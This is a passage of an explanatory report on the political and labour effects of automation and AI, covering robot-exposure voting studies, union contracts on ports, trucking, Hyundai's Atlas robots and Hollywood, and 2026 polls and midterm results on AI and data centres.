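Most of the evidence that automation changes votes comes from studies of industrial robots, which mainly took over factory work. Places that gained more robots moved towards Donald Trump in 2016 and, in Western Europe, towards radical-right nationalist parties such as France's Rassemblement National. AI threatens the jobs of different people, many of them graduates who benefited from earlier technology, and they may not react as factory workers did.

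*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) cites a 2018 estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that each extra robot in a local American labour market reduced employment there by about six jobs. Wages also fell, mostly in the bottom half of the pay scale, and the job losses were worst among men and people without a college education.

### Robots and the 2016 American election

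Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, tested whether robots helped Trump win the presidency. They gave each of 722 local labour markets a score based on its mix of industries and how many robots those industries added nationally between 2011 and 2015. If a tenth of an area's workers made cars, and American carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers, cars would contribute 2 to the area's score. They compared these scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

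The Republican vote share rose by 5.9 percentage points in the average county. It rose by about 1.3 points more in a county with high exposure to robots (the 75th percentile) than in one with low exposure (the 25th). The gap shrinks to about 0.4 points after comparing counties within the same state and adjusting for education, race, manufacturing jobs, Chinese imports and other differences.

A local slump or boom could affect both robot purchases and votes. To reduce this problem, Frey and colleagues recalculated the scores using each area's industries in 1980, long before the election. With all the adjustments, the gap is then about 0.9 points. They also replaced the American robot figures with those of ten European countries, but with all the adjustments this version barely predicts where American robots went. Its margin of error runs from a large loss for Trump to a very large gain.

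The study's most striking claim is that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency if robot exposure had grown 95% less. With 75% less growth, Trump still wins. Even in the 95% scenario, Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percentage points. By the study's own figures, Trump would have kept the state and the presidency if the true effect were 10% smaller than estimated. It could easily be that much smaller, because the standard error is almost 30% of the estimate. The study is fair evidence that robots helped Trump but poor evidence that they decided the election.

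County results also can't show who changed their vote. The extra Republican votes may have come from people who had lost their jobs, colleagues who feared losing theirs, or shopkeepers whose customers had less to spend.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli and colleagues studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They scored regions in much the same way, and used robot adoption in other countries to predict how many robots each industry would install. A political shift in Lombardy shouldn't affect how many robots German carmakers buy, so this method helps separate the effect of robots on votes from other local changes.

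The radical right's vote share was about 1.8 percentage points higher in a region one standard deviation more exposed than another. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.2 to 3.4 points, and these parties won 5.7% of the vote on average. Left-wing parties did not gain from exposure, and the mainstream left may have lost votes.

A person's current job can be a misleading measure of exposure to robots. A former factory worker who now cleans a fast-food restaurant looks safe from robots, although robots may be the reason for the change. To estimate individuals' exposure, Anelli and colleagues used age, sex, education and region to predict which job each survey respondent would probably have had in the early 1990s. They then multiplied the automation risk of those jobs by the pace of robot adoption in the country.

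A later version of this work is Anelli, Colantone and Stanig's *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than those at the 25th, in a sample where average support was only about 5%, according to Bocconi University's *Robots in Europe vote for the radical right* (2021).

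The individual measure relies on age, sex and education, and less-educated men might favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. The 2021 result holds after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and exposure to globalisation, but surveys measure such attitudes imperfectly. The regional results don't depend on anyone's age, sex or education, and they agree with the individual results, which makes the overall finding more believable.

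### Why would losing work push people to the right?

Lost income is the simplest explanation. Europeans more exposed to robots felt worse off and were less likely to have a permanent contract. But lost income should also help the left, because workers whose jobs are at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution.

Anelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the left didn't benefit. Governments had less money after the financial crisis, so promises of compensation became less believable. Mainstream parties of left and right had also adopted similar welfare policies. Trade unions, which used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties, had grown weaker. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the decline of unions was probably part of the reason, and that the team was collecting data to test the idea.

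Fear of losing status may explain more. A skilled factory worker can lose respect while keeping the same pay. Thomas Kurer studied workers in routine jobs in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to Brookings, those who kept their jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right, while those who lost or left them supported left-wing parties and were 6% to 15% more likely not to vote. The threat of decline seems to push people to the right more than decline itself does.

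A study of 11 countries by Im, Mayer, Palier and Rovny found that people at risk from automation were more likely to vote for the radical right, mostly at the expense of the mainstream right, according to the Institute for the Future of Work. Radical-right parties mainly win over voters who fear losing social or economic standing.

But status probably isn't the whole explanation, because the 2021 European result also holds after adjusting for status threat. If robots affected votes only by making people fear for their status, that adjustment should have removed most of the effect, unless the survey measured the fear badly.

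Voters may also blame migrants or foreign competitors for losses that machines cause. In an experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe, participants chose to lay off more immigrant workers when a company cut jobs because of automation than when it was simply restructuring. Other research finds that people want protection from imports even when they know technology caused the job losses.

But many people do notice that machines replace workers. In a 2014 poll of 1,002 Americans aged 25 to 54 without jobs, 35% said replacement by technology was a reason they weren't working, and 32% said the same of jobs moving overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines. Such people may still vote on trade and immigration because those are the issues politicians offer policies on. Andrew Yang did campaign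 for president on technological unemployment in 2020, but won little support.

### Evidence against a backlash

Some researchers doubt that automation turns voters against the system. The political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the threat that automation poses to jobs, and their policy preferences barely changed. This is evidence against the idea that voters would stop blaming migrants and trade if someone explained the facts. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to losing work, since reading about automation affects people much less than losing a job.

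A second objection is that studies of robots focus on workers who lose out. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll tracked British workers from 1997 to 2017 alongside the growth of computers and software in their industries. Workers with middle and high levels of education gained economically from this growth. They also became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives and whichever party was in government.

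The two sets of findings are compatible because digital technology produced a small group of angry losers and a much larger group of contented winners, who helped keep politics stable. If AI turns some of those winners into losers, governments could lose support they have relied on for decades. If robots lag and skilled manual workers get higher pay, Gallego and colleagues' findings suggest that those workers might start to favour incumbents, but nobody has yet observed this.

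### How do educated voters react to AI?

The first studies of AI and voting disagree, partly because one measures workers' fear of being replaced and another measures AI hiring, which can raise the incomes of the same kind of worker.

Knotz, in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, used a survey of about 23,400 people in 27 countries by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About a third of graduates and a similar share of non-graduates thought it likely that a robot, software or AI would replace them within five years. Graduates who thought so were about 3 percentage points more likely than other graduates to support the populist right. They were about 2 points less likely to support the left, but this difference could be due to chance. Support for green and mainstream conservative parties hardly differed between the two groups.

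Fear of replacement also made graduates more supportive of unemployment benefits, taxes on robots and similar compensation, which moved some of them to the left. But the fear had other, stronger effects that moved graduates to the right. Knotz suspects a growing preference for strong authority explains this, but couldn't test it.

Among people without degrees, fear of replacement made no significant difference to support for the populist right. This seems to conflict with the robot studies, but Knotz found that among the least educated who felt at risk, support rose with household income, reaching about 30% near the top of the income range. The pattern fits the status explanation, since higher earners had more to lose.

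Pessimism could produce both fear of replacement and support for the populist right, so Knotz's results don't show that one causes the other. The survey ended just before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how graduates reacted to chatbots or agents.

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) found that AI helped the Democrats between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The study used millions of job advertisements to measure the share of each county's labour demand that came from AI jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 points. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

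They give two reasons for the gain. Moderate voters rewarded the Democrats, who held the presidency, for a better local economy, much as the winners in Gallego and colleagues' study rewarded British governments. AI jobs also attracted graduates, who lean Democratic, so part of the gain came from new residents rather than from voters changing their minds.

The estimate is surprisingly large, since one standard deviation is only about a 0.1% increase in AI's share of vacancies, which seems too small to change so many votes through hiring alone. AI job advertisements may also be more common in places that were prospering for other reasons, although the result held after adjusting for robots, import competition and the pandemic. The study measures hiring for AI jobs, so it can't show how people vote when they lose work to AI.

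A British study, *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025), comes closer to that question. It combines 29 rounds of a voter survey between 2017 and 2024 with records of job vacancies by occupation. Inglese expected workers whose prospects AI threatened to come to see society as less fair, and to move towards the left and parties outside the mainstream. Antoniades and colleagues summarise the result as a possible shift to the left among young people.

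*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) offers evidence on whether office workers could feel the same loss of status as factory workers. In a survey of 8,234 people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, 20% of workers said they would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. The share was 21% among white-collar workers and 17% among blue-collar workers, and people at all income levels gave similar reasons for valuing their work. Some workers in both groups therefore value work for its own sake.

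Jacobs also asked about politics, in most depth in Britain. People who worked mainly for pay were the most negative about AI's political effects in general. But people who valued their job for its purpose, company or prestige reacted more strongly if they expected AI to damage their industry, and their belief that the political system is "rigged" rose most steeply. The survey shows only that these attitudes go together, but if the link is causal, replacing lost wages might not calm these workers. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the survey.

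### Why office workers might react differently

Office workers live in different places from factory workers, and this could change how much their votes affect elections. Brookings finds that many of the workers most affected by AI are in and around big cities. The political effect is conjecture. A shift in votes in a city that already heavily favors one party may change no seats in a legislature. Robots, by contrast, arrived in states that decided the 2016 election. But American presidential votes count by state, so discontented office workers in Atlanta or Philadelphia could still affect the result.

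Existing party loyalties differ too. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work, according to *The Politics of AI*, which draws on a Gallup survey of workers. Democrats also tend to work in occupations more exposed to AI. Nobody yet knows whether these workers would change party if they lost work. They might first press their own party for protection, and graduates in Knotz's survey were less likely than others to support the populist right. Those who did switch would be leaving the left, whereas in the study of 11 countries the radical right took most of its at-risk voters from the mainstream right.

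In studies of earlier technology, Kurer found that displaced routine workers voted less, and Gallego and colleagues found that workers who gained from the technology voted more. If displaced accountants also stopped voting, governments would have less to fear from them at elections. But graduates usually vote at higher rates than other people, and they might keep voting after losing their jobs. Well-paid professionals can also give money to candidates who promise to restrict AI, though they can give less once they lose their salaries. These points about professionals' turnout and donations are conjecture.

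Some office workers can also protect themselves without changing how anyone votes. Lawyers, doctors and accountants have professional bodies that can ask regulators to reserve certain work for qualified people. Software developers and marketing staff usually don't need a licence, so they might depend more on elections. A plausible guess is that this would split office workers politically, with some defending existing rules and others demanding new ones.

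People may react less strongly when employers create fewer jobs than when they lay workers off. Young people in exposed occupations have mostly missed out on new jobs rather than lost existing ones, so often no office has closed and there are no former colleagues to organise. A graduate rejected forty times may not know whether the cause was AI, interest rates or a weak application.

European research on robots suggests that such losses can still affect votes. Anelli and colleagues' individual measure counts people as exposed if they would probably have held a threatened job in the past, even if they never did, and exposed people were more likely to support the radical right. This tests the idea only in part, because the measure doesn't separate people who never held such a job from people who lost one. The young people in those studies were also missing out on factory jobs that their region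 used to offer. Graduates who can't find a first office job are missing out on work that their degree had led them to expect, and researchers haven't yet tested whether that has the same political effect.

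## How are unions bargaining over robots and AI?

Workers with a union can respond to automation without waiting for an election, by bargaining with their employer over which machines it brings in, who operates them and who gets the savings. Their chances of success depend on how hard they are to replace and how much a strike would cost the employer.

### What makes a group of workers powerful?

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall used plasterers to explain the main conditions under which a group of workers can raise its pay by striking. Builders can't finish a house without plaster, and plasterers' wages are a small part of its price. If plasterers strike, a builder loses far more from an unfinished house than from raising their pay. Plasterers lose this bargaining power if another material or another group of workers can do the job.

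The robot lag preserves the bargaining advantage of people whose work needs dexterity. If copywriters or bookkeepers strike, their employer can give some of the work to an AI system the same day or send it abroad. An employer whose electricians strike has to find other electricians, who often need a licence.

Dockers, by contrast, handle shipping containers, which are standard steel boxes. Moving them takes little of the manipulation that is hard for robots. At one terminal in Long Beach, California, autonomous trucks and cranes already replace human operators, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Dockers are powerful mainly because so much trade depends on their work.

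Even a very small group can have this kind of power. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen, roughly 2% of the workers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, were negotiating a contract. They control the terminal gates and track critical cargo. Their employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle about 85% of Long Beach's cargo and 33% of Los Angeles's, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). On 20 November, when the extended contract was due to expire, more than 110 trade associations were urging a deal (Schuler 2026, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal*). Cameras and software could probably do part of the watchmen's job, but the employers can't install them during a strike.

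Unions' power to stop production also gives employers a reason to automate. According to Labor Notes, port employers want machines partly to make strikes less effective.

Most American office staff don't belong to a union or control a chokepoint. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 10% of American employees belong to a union, including roughly a third in the public sector and 6% in the private sector. Membership is about one in six in transport and warehousing and one in ten in construction, but only 1% to 2% in finance and in professional and technical services. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) cites a Brookings finding that the industries most threatened by generative AI are among the least unionised. In Sweden, by contrast, office staff are more likely than manual workers to belong to a union.

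### Dockworkers on the US East Coast

On 1 October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) began its first coastwide strike since 1977, closing container ports from New England to Texas. After three days the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years. The top hourly rate will rise from $39 to $63, according to Fortune (2025).

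The two sides postponed the issue of automation, and talks over it broke down in November. The employers argued in USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical* (2024) that ports had little new land and needed technology to move more cargo through existing sites. Donald Trump, then president-elect, backed the union in December. Lloyd's List (2025) reported that the employers gave up their automation demands in January 2025 in return for new wording on technology. In February, nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract.

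The text published by USMX runs until 30 September 2030 and contains four main rules on machines:

- Employers may not use "fully-automated" terminals or container-handling equipment, meaning any that are "devoid of human interaction".
- Nobody may remotely operate the cranes that lift containers on and off ships.
- Employers may not introduce other significant technology until they agree staffing with the union or an arbitrator decides it.
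- New yard cranes need at least one operator each whenever the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time.

FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* adds that the contract bars AI from clerical work.

These rules still allow much automation. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, yard cranes travel part of their path by themselves, and workers use video feeds to control them as they lift and place containers. Employers can therefore assign several cranes to one worker. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. If one worker could handle four cranes without the contract's rules, the new cranes would need nine operators instead of 36. The contract takes away that saving at busy times, but the port can still stack containers more densely.

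An employer that wants a new machine also doesn't have to wait very long. The union and employer have 120 days to agree locally, and a joint committee then has 30 days. Any remaining dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the hearing's end. These limits add up to seven months, plus the hearing, unless both sides extend them.

An employer pays $10,000 a day if an audit finds that it has broken the rules. At the top rate of $63 an hour, that would buy about 159 hours of work, enough to staff six or seven jobs around the clock. A large terminal might save more than the fine by breaking the rules, so the union's right to stop work if the employer won't acknowledge the violation may matter more.

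Dockers on the West Coast, who belong to a different union, explicitly recognised employers' right to automate in their 2008 agreement, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019), and two automated terminals in southern California followed. In a video, the ILA blamed automation there for the loss of some 600 jobs, while the shipping company Maersk pointed to figures showing that the number of local dockers had grown (Journal of Commerce). Those figures count anyone paid for even one hour, and rising trade could hide jobs lost to machines, so neither side's number establishes how automation affected jobs.

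### Teamsters and driverless vehicles

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which represents many American lorry drivers, has asked lawmakers to require a human operator on board autonomous vehicles, because drivers can't strike against a company that employs no drivers. California's legislature passed such a bill for heavy vehicles in 2023 and another in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The union has backed similar proposals in other states, including Massachusetts.

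A rule like this removes most of the wage savings from a driverless lorry, although the lorry could still run for longer hours if the law let the operator rest on the way. Companies can also avoid the rule by starting in a state without one. Aurora, a self-driving company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer, not a union.

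In 2026 a Teamsters spokesman, Matt McQuaid, was still sceptical of driverless trucks, saying people had been promising them "next year" for at least 15 years (Wilkins, 2026, *Trade Unions Alarmed by Robots Designed to Do Blue Collar Work*). David White of the machinists' union worried instead that robots were advancing too fast for unions to plan. Either way, there is a case for bargaining early, while companies still depend on drivers, who can stop deliveries.

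### Hyundai's workers and Atlas

Workers at Hyundai in South Korea began bargaining over humanoid robots years before any were due in their factories. Hyundai plans to use Atlas, a humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. On 22 January 2026 the Korean union warned of "employment shocks" and said that no robot could enter the workplace without its agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026).

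In June more than 86% of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted to allow a strike. The union demanded guaranteed jobs and working conditions related to AI, along with a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit (Lee 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). It also wanted a later retirement age and fixed monthly pay for some workers, according to *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), an article in the Chinese car-industry publication 汽车商业评论.

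Fixed pay would protect workers from a loss that doesn't appear in layoff figures. Suppose someone works 40 regular hours a week and ten hours of overtime at time and a half, earning 55 hours' regular pay. If a robot takes over the overtime work, that person keeps the job but loses 27% of their pay.

Between 13 July and 21 August the union stopped work 15 times for a total of 60 hours, including its first full-day strike since 2016. Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the lost output at about 55,200 vehicles and the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion). Another estimate is just over 1 trillion won. Some of those sales may have been delayed rather than lost.

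On 25 August Hyundai and its union reached a deal, which 61.55% of voting members approved. It raised basic monthly pay by 100,000 won and gave workers a bonus of 400% of base pay plus 12.7 million won. On technology, Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* that Hyundai will keep the union informed and work with it on changes in manufacturing. The reported terms do not include fixed monthly pay or a union veto over robots.

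Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 production workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the deal as a trade of automation for job security, but also reports that more than 2,000 workers reach retirement age each year. Even with the 500 hires, the workforce would shrink by about 3,500 in two years without layoffs, unless Hyundai hires more people or keeps some retirement-age workers on.

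Robots were only one of the issues. Hyundai said the strike was about pay and conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would go only to the American plant (Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, doesn't mention robots among the main disputes, but Lee names new technology as one of the key issues that held up a deal. By September the Atlas training centre in Georgia was in full operation, and Hyundai planned to use about 25,000 of the robots in its own and Kia's factories worldwide over the next few years (Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*).

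### Film and television writers and actors

Hollywood's writers and actors are a useful comparison because much of what they produce is digital. In 2023, American screenwriters struck for 148 days and film and television actors for 118, partly over AI.

The writers' contract doesn't ban studios from using AI, but a studio can't require writers to use it, must tell them if material the studio gives them came from AI, and can't use such material to reduce their credit or pay. The contract also sets minimum numbers of writers for many television series, much as the dockers' contract sets a minimum number of crane operators. The actors won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. Studios need consent to make and use them and must pay for the work a replica does. The writers' and actors' contracts both ran until mid-2026.

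Digital replicas of actors could also weaken a strike, because a studio could keep producing scenes while the actors refused to work. Video-game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024, and in July 2025 they approved a contract that lets them suspend consent during a strike for new material made with their replicas. Dockworkers don't need such a clause as long as a person has to operate every crane.

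Hollywood's writers and actors had unusual advantages for digital workers. Their unions cover most of the industry, and audiences pay to see particular actors. The US Copyright Office also won't register work that no human created, so a studio might be unable to stop others from copying a script written entirely by AI. An accounts department has none of these protections, so Hollywood's terms are probably close to the best that digital workers can expect, and most offices are unlikely to match them.

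### The trades that build data centres

Electricians, pipefitters and other building workers gain directly from AI because they build the data centres it runs in. Like Marshall's plasterers, they can also delay a whole project even though their wages are a small part of its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre will earn its owner $300 million a month once it opens, and 2,000 electricians each ask for another $10 an hour. At 170 hours a month, the raise would cost $3.4 million a month, while each month of delay would cost the owner almost 90 times as much in lost revenue, so an owner in a hurry might agree to the raise.

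Building unions have generally supported data-centre projects, especially when developers commit to union labour. This can put them at odds with neighbours who oppose the buildings and with other unions. Faster construction gives electricians work, but it also adds computers that may replace call-centre staff. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, includes unions on both sides. Electricians' interests may change too, since the same computers might one day control robots that can pull cable.

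Dockers also benefit a little. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach each handled record cargo in September 2026, and some of it was equipment for AI data centres.

### When software manages manual workers

Software can direct manual workers long before a robot can do their job. In a warehouse, a handheld scanner records each item a worker picks. The software compares the worker's pace with a target, chooses the next item and alerts a manager if the worker stops for too long. If a higher target raises the worker's pace from 300 items an hour to 330 and hourly pay stays the same, the labour cost of each item falls by 9%.

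Software that makes people work faster can make robots less attractive. In the earlier cost calculation, a robot working at half human speed cost $22 to do what a person does in an hour for $30. If software makes people 10% faster, the robot's cost to match an hour of human work rises to about $24, so the human job lasts longer but becomes harder.

Since 2022 California has required large warehouses to tell workers their quotas, and has banned quotas that prevent meal or toilet breaks. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required human oversight when software disciplines or dismisses workers. A 2024 European Union law bars platforms such as ride-hailing apps from dismissing workers by software alone, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement it.

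#### Is work reorganised before it is automated?

*Patchwork Nation* argues that companies go through a "pre-automation" phase, in which they turn stable jobs into contract work or piecework before automating the pieces. Its examples are taxi drivers who became Uber drivers and may be replaced by driverless cars, and postal couriers whose work went to Amazon contractors and may go to drones. After automation, people still have to make up for the machines' failures. Airport cleaners mop up water that floor-cleaning robots spill, and recycling sorters pick out by hand what jammed robot arms miss.

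The examples of cleaners and sorters fit what is known about robot reliability, but the taxi example is weak. Many American taxi drivers were already independent contractors who rented their cabs before Uber existed, and Google's self-driving project is as old as Uber. Uber's model may make drivers easier to replace because they have no contract to defend, but self-driving technology didn't depend on that model.

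Dock work contradicts the account more directly. Before containers arrived in the 1950s, foremen hired many dockers by the day. Afterwards there were fewer jobs, but they were more secure because the ILA had won guaranteed incomes in New York and payments for the work that containers removed. Hyundai's Georgia plant doesn't fit either, because it opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees and had no old jobs to break up. Reorganising jobs seems to be a common route to automation where workers have little bargaining power, but not a necessary stage.

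#### Recording workers to train robots

Some workers now produce data that could help replace them, including the teleoperators and app users described earlier. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2025 that employees of a data company in southern India had also repeatedly folded towels with cameras strapped to their heads.

The actors' terms suggest that such workers could ask companies to get their consent, pay them when reusing a recording, and limit what it is used to train. But their recordings are easier to replace than an actor's face, because one person folds a towel much like another. Figure's app has paid less than a dollar per video on average. A single worker who refuses has almost no effect on the data supply. A union could bargain over recording across a whole warehouse, though the company might still buy similar footage elsewhere.

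### Can a contract delay automation, or only set its price?

The dockers' container royalties are the oldest evidence on this question. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid royalties on arriving containers that ILA members didn't pack, and the money tops up dockers' wages. The royalties didn't stop containers from taking over. The first royalty is still $1 a ton, and inflation has removed about nine-tenths of its value. The union has added further royalties, and the new contract ended a cap that had let employers keep half of the money above a tonnage limit.

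Fully automated terminals already work in Long Beach, so the ban on them at East and Gulf Coast ports is delaying automation there until at least 2030. The ban works because one contract covers ports along both coasts, so an employer can't easily move to a non-union port nearby. Hyundai, by contrast, can put its Atlas robots in Georgia while it negotiates in Korea. Most American warehouse workers, including those at Amazon, have no contract that could slow the adoption of robots. Amazon's automation plans mainly affect people it hasn't yet hired.

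Staffing rules can also delay robots by making them more expensive to use. If a contract required one operator, at $30 an hour, for each of the $5-an-hour robots described earlier, a robot working at half human speed would cost $70 for the work a person does in an hour. No employer would buy it to save labour. It would become worthwhile only when it worked about 17% faster than a person. A staffing rule can therefore keep slow robots out, but it loses that effect as they speed up.

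A delay helps workers close to retirement the most. At 2,000 retirements a year, about half of the Hyundai union's current members would leave within ten years. A contract that held back robots for a decade would protect those members until they retired, but it would not help young people who hoped to replace them.

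## How have voters and parties reacted to AI so far?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and in November 2026 voters in ten states used local ballot measures to oppose the data centres it runs in. They worried about losing work, but also about electricity bills, corruption and children's safety. The reaction so far only partly supports some commentators' prediction that AI will become an unusually powerful political issue because machines are taking over office work first.

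### Do people think AI is moving too fast?

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

Earlier polls had similar results (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*; Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026; YouGov, 2026).

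| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What the question was about | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | The use of AI in the US | About 60% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | How AI is advancing | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | How AI is advancing | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | How AI technology is developing in the US | 64% | 8% |

The polls differ in ways that affect the results. Fox asked registered voters, while the others asked adults in general. Pew also recorded "not sure" answers, which 16% gave. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly, a larger share than AP-NORC found seven months later. These polls therefore don't show that concern grew during the year.

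However, the parties may have moved apart. When YouGov asked again at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap was 22 points. By then President Trump was arguing against a slowdown, and some Republicans may have come to agree with him. The two pollsters may also classify independents differently, which could explain part of the change.

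Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

Reactions also differ by region. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The American reaction may therefore be a poor guide to how voters in countries such as South Korea or Brazil will respond.

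### What do people fear about jobs?

About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers as AI develops. A similar share said the same about keeping AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 March, found that seven in ten people expected AI to cut jobs. Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic. This fits the payroll records, which show that the youngest workers in jobs exposed to AI have fared worst.

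People who expect AI to cut jobs don't necessarily expect to lose their own. In the survey that Knotz analysed, graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to expect to lose their jobs, even before ChatGPT's release.

Many people also expect different groups to lose out from AI than exposure studies suggest. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* summarises a YouGov poll in which Americans thought low-paid workers were at risk and high earners and large technology companies were likely to benefit. People who believe this will be slow to see lawyers and accountants as victims.

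Some people worry more about electricity than about job losses. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 21% of people named job loss as their biggest concern, 29% named higher electricity costs and 24% named the risk of blackouts. Before any mention of cost, 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

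### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

McGuire points out in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy was not a factor in the 2024 presidential election. As late as March 2026, Sanders and Schneier complained in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) that few leaders were taking a strong stand on it. By November, candidates from both parties were campaigning on AI-related job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and the time children spend with chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale.

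*The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counts 136 races for Congress or governor with ads on what the group calls tech accountability. From 2020 to 2024, it had found only two ads by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech. The most common themes in 2026 were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Other ads called for pauses on data centres, warned of AI's dangers, or accused insurers of using AI to deny health care.

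#### Votes on data centres

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, almost 20 of which were in Ohio. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

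Democrats also campaigned on a hard line on data centres in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where they won governorships long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

Some objections were practical, such as water use and electricity bills, but others were closer to unease. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about one particular thing AI had done.

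#### Did AI decide the election?

Two polls differ widely on how much AI influenced people's votes. Buchanan's firm found that 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

Both results can be right, because voters can call several issues major factors but name only one as the main reason for their vote. NBC also combined AI with data centres, so its figure would include voters angry about their electricity bills. It seems that many voters cared about AI but few chose a candidate because of it.

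Democrats won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats in the midterms. Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Others, including Talking Points Memo in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), give AI more weight. These views differ less than they seem to, because AI can add to discontent about prices without being the main reason for anyone's vote.

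Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on campaigns, by Gage's count. Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict regulation and is funded by technology investors and the family of an OpenAI co-founder, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. All 11 candidates targeted by two groups hostile to the AI industry also lost. These results are only weak evidence that opposing AI companies wins elections, because most of the losing candidates in both sets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

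The Public First network, which wants binding safety rules and received much of its money from Anthropic, backed candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost. Since the same network backed them all, party probably affected their results more than AI did.

### Do affluent workers get faster help?

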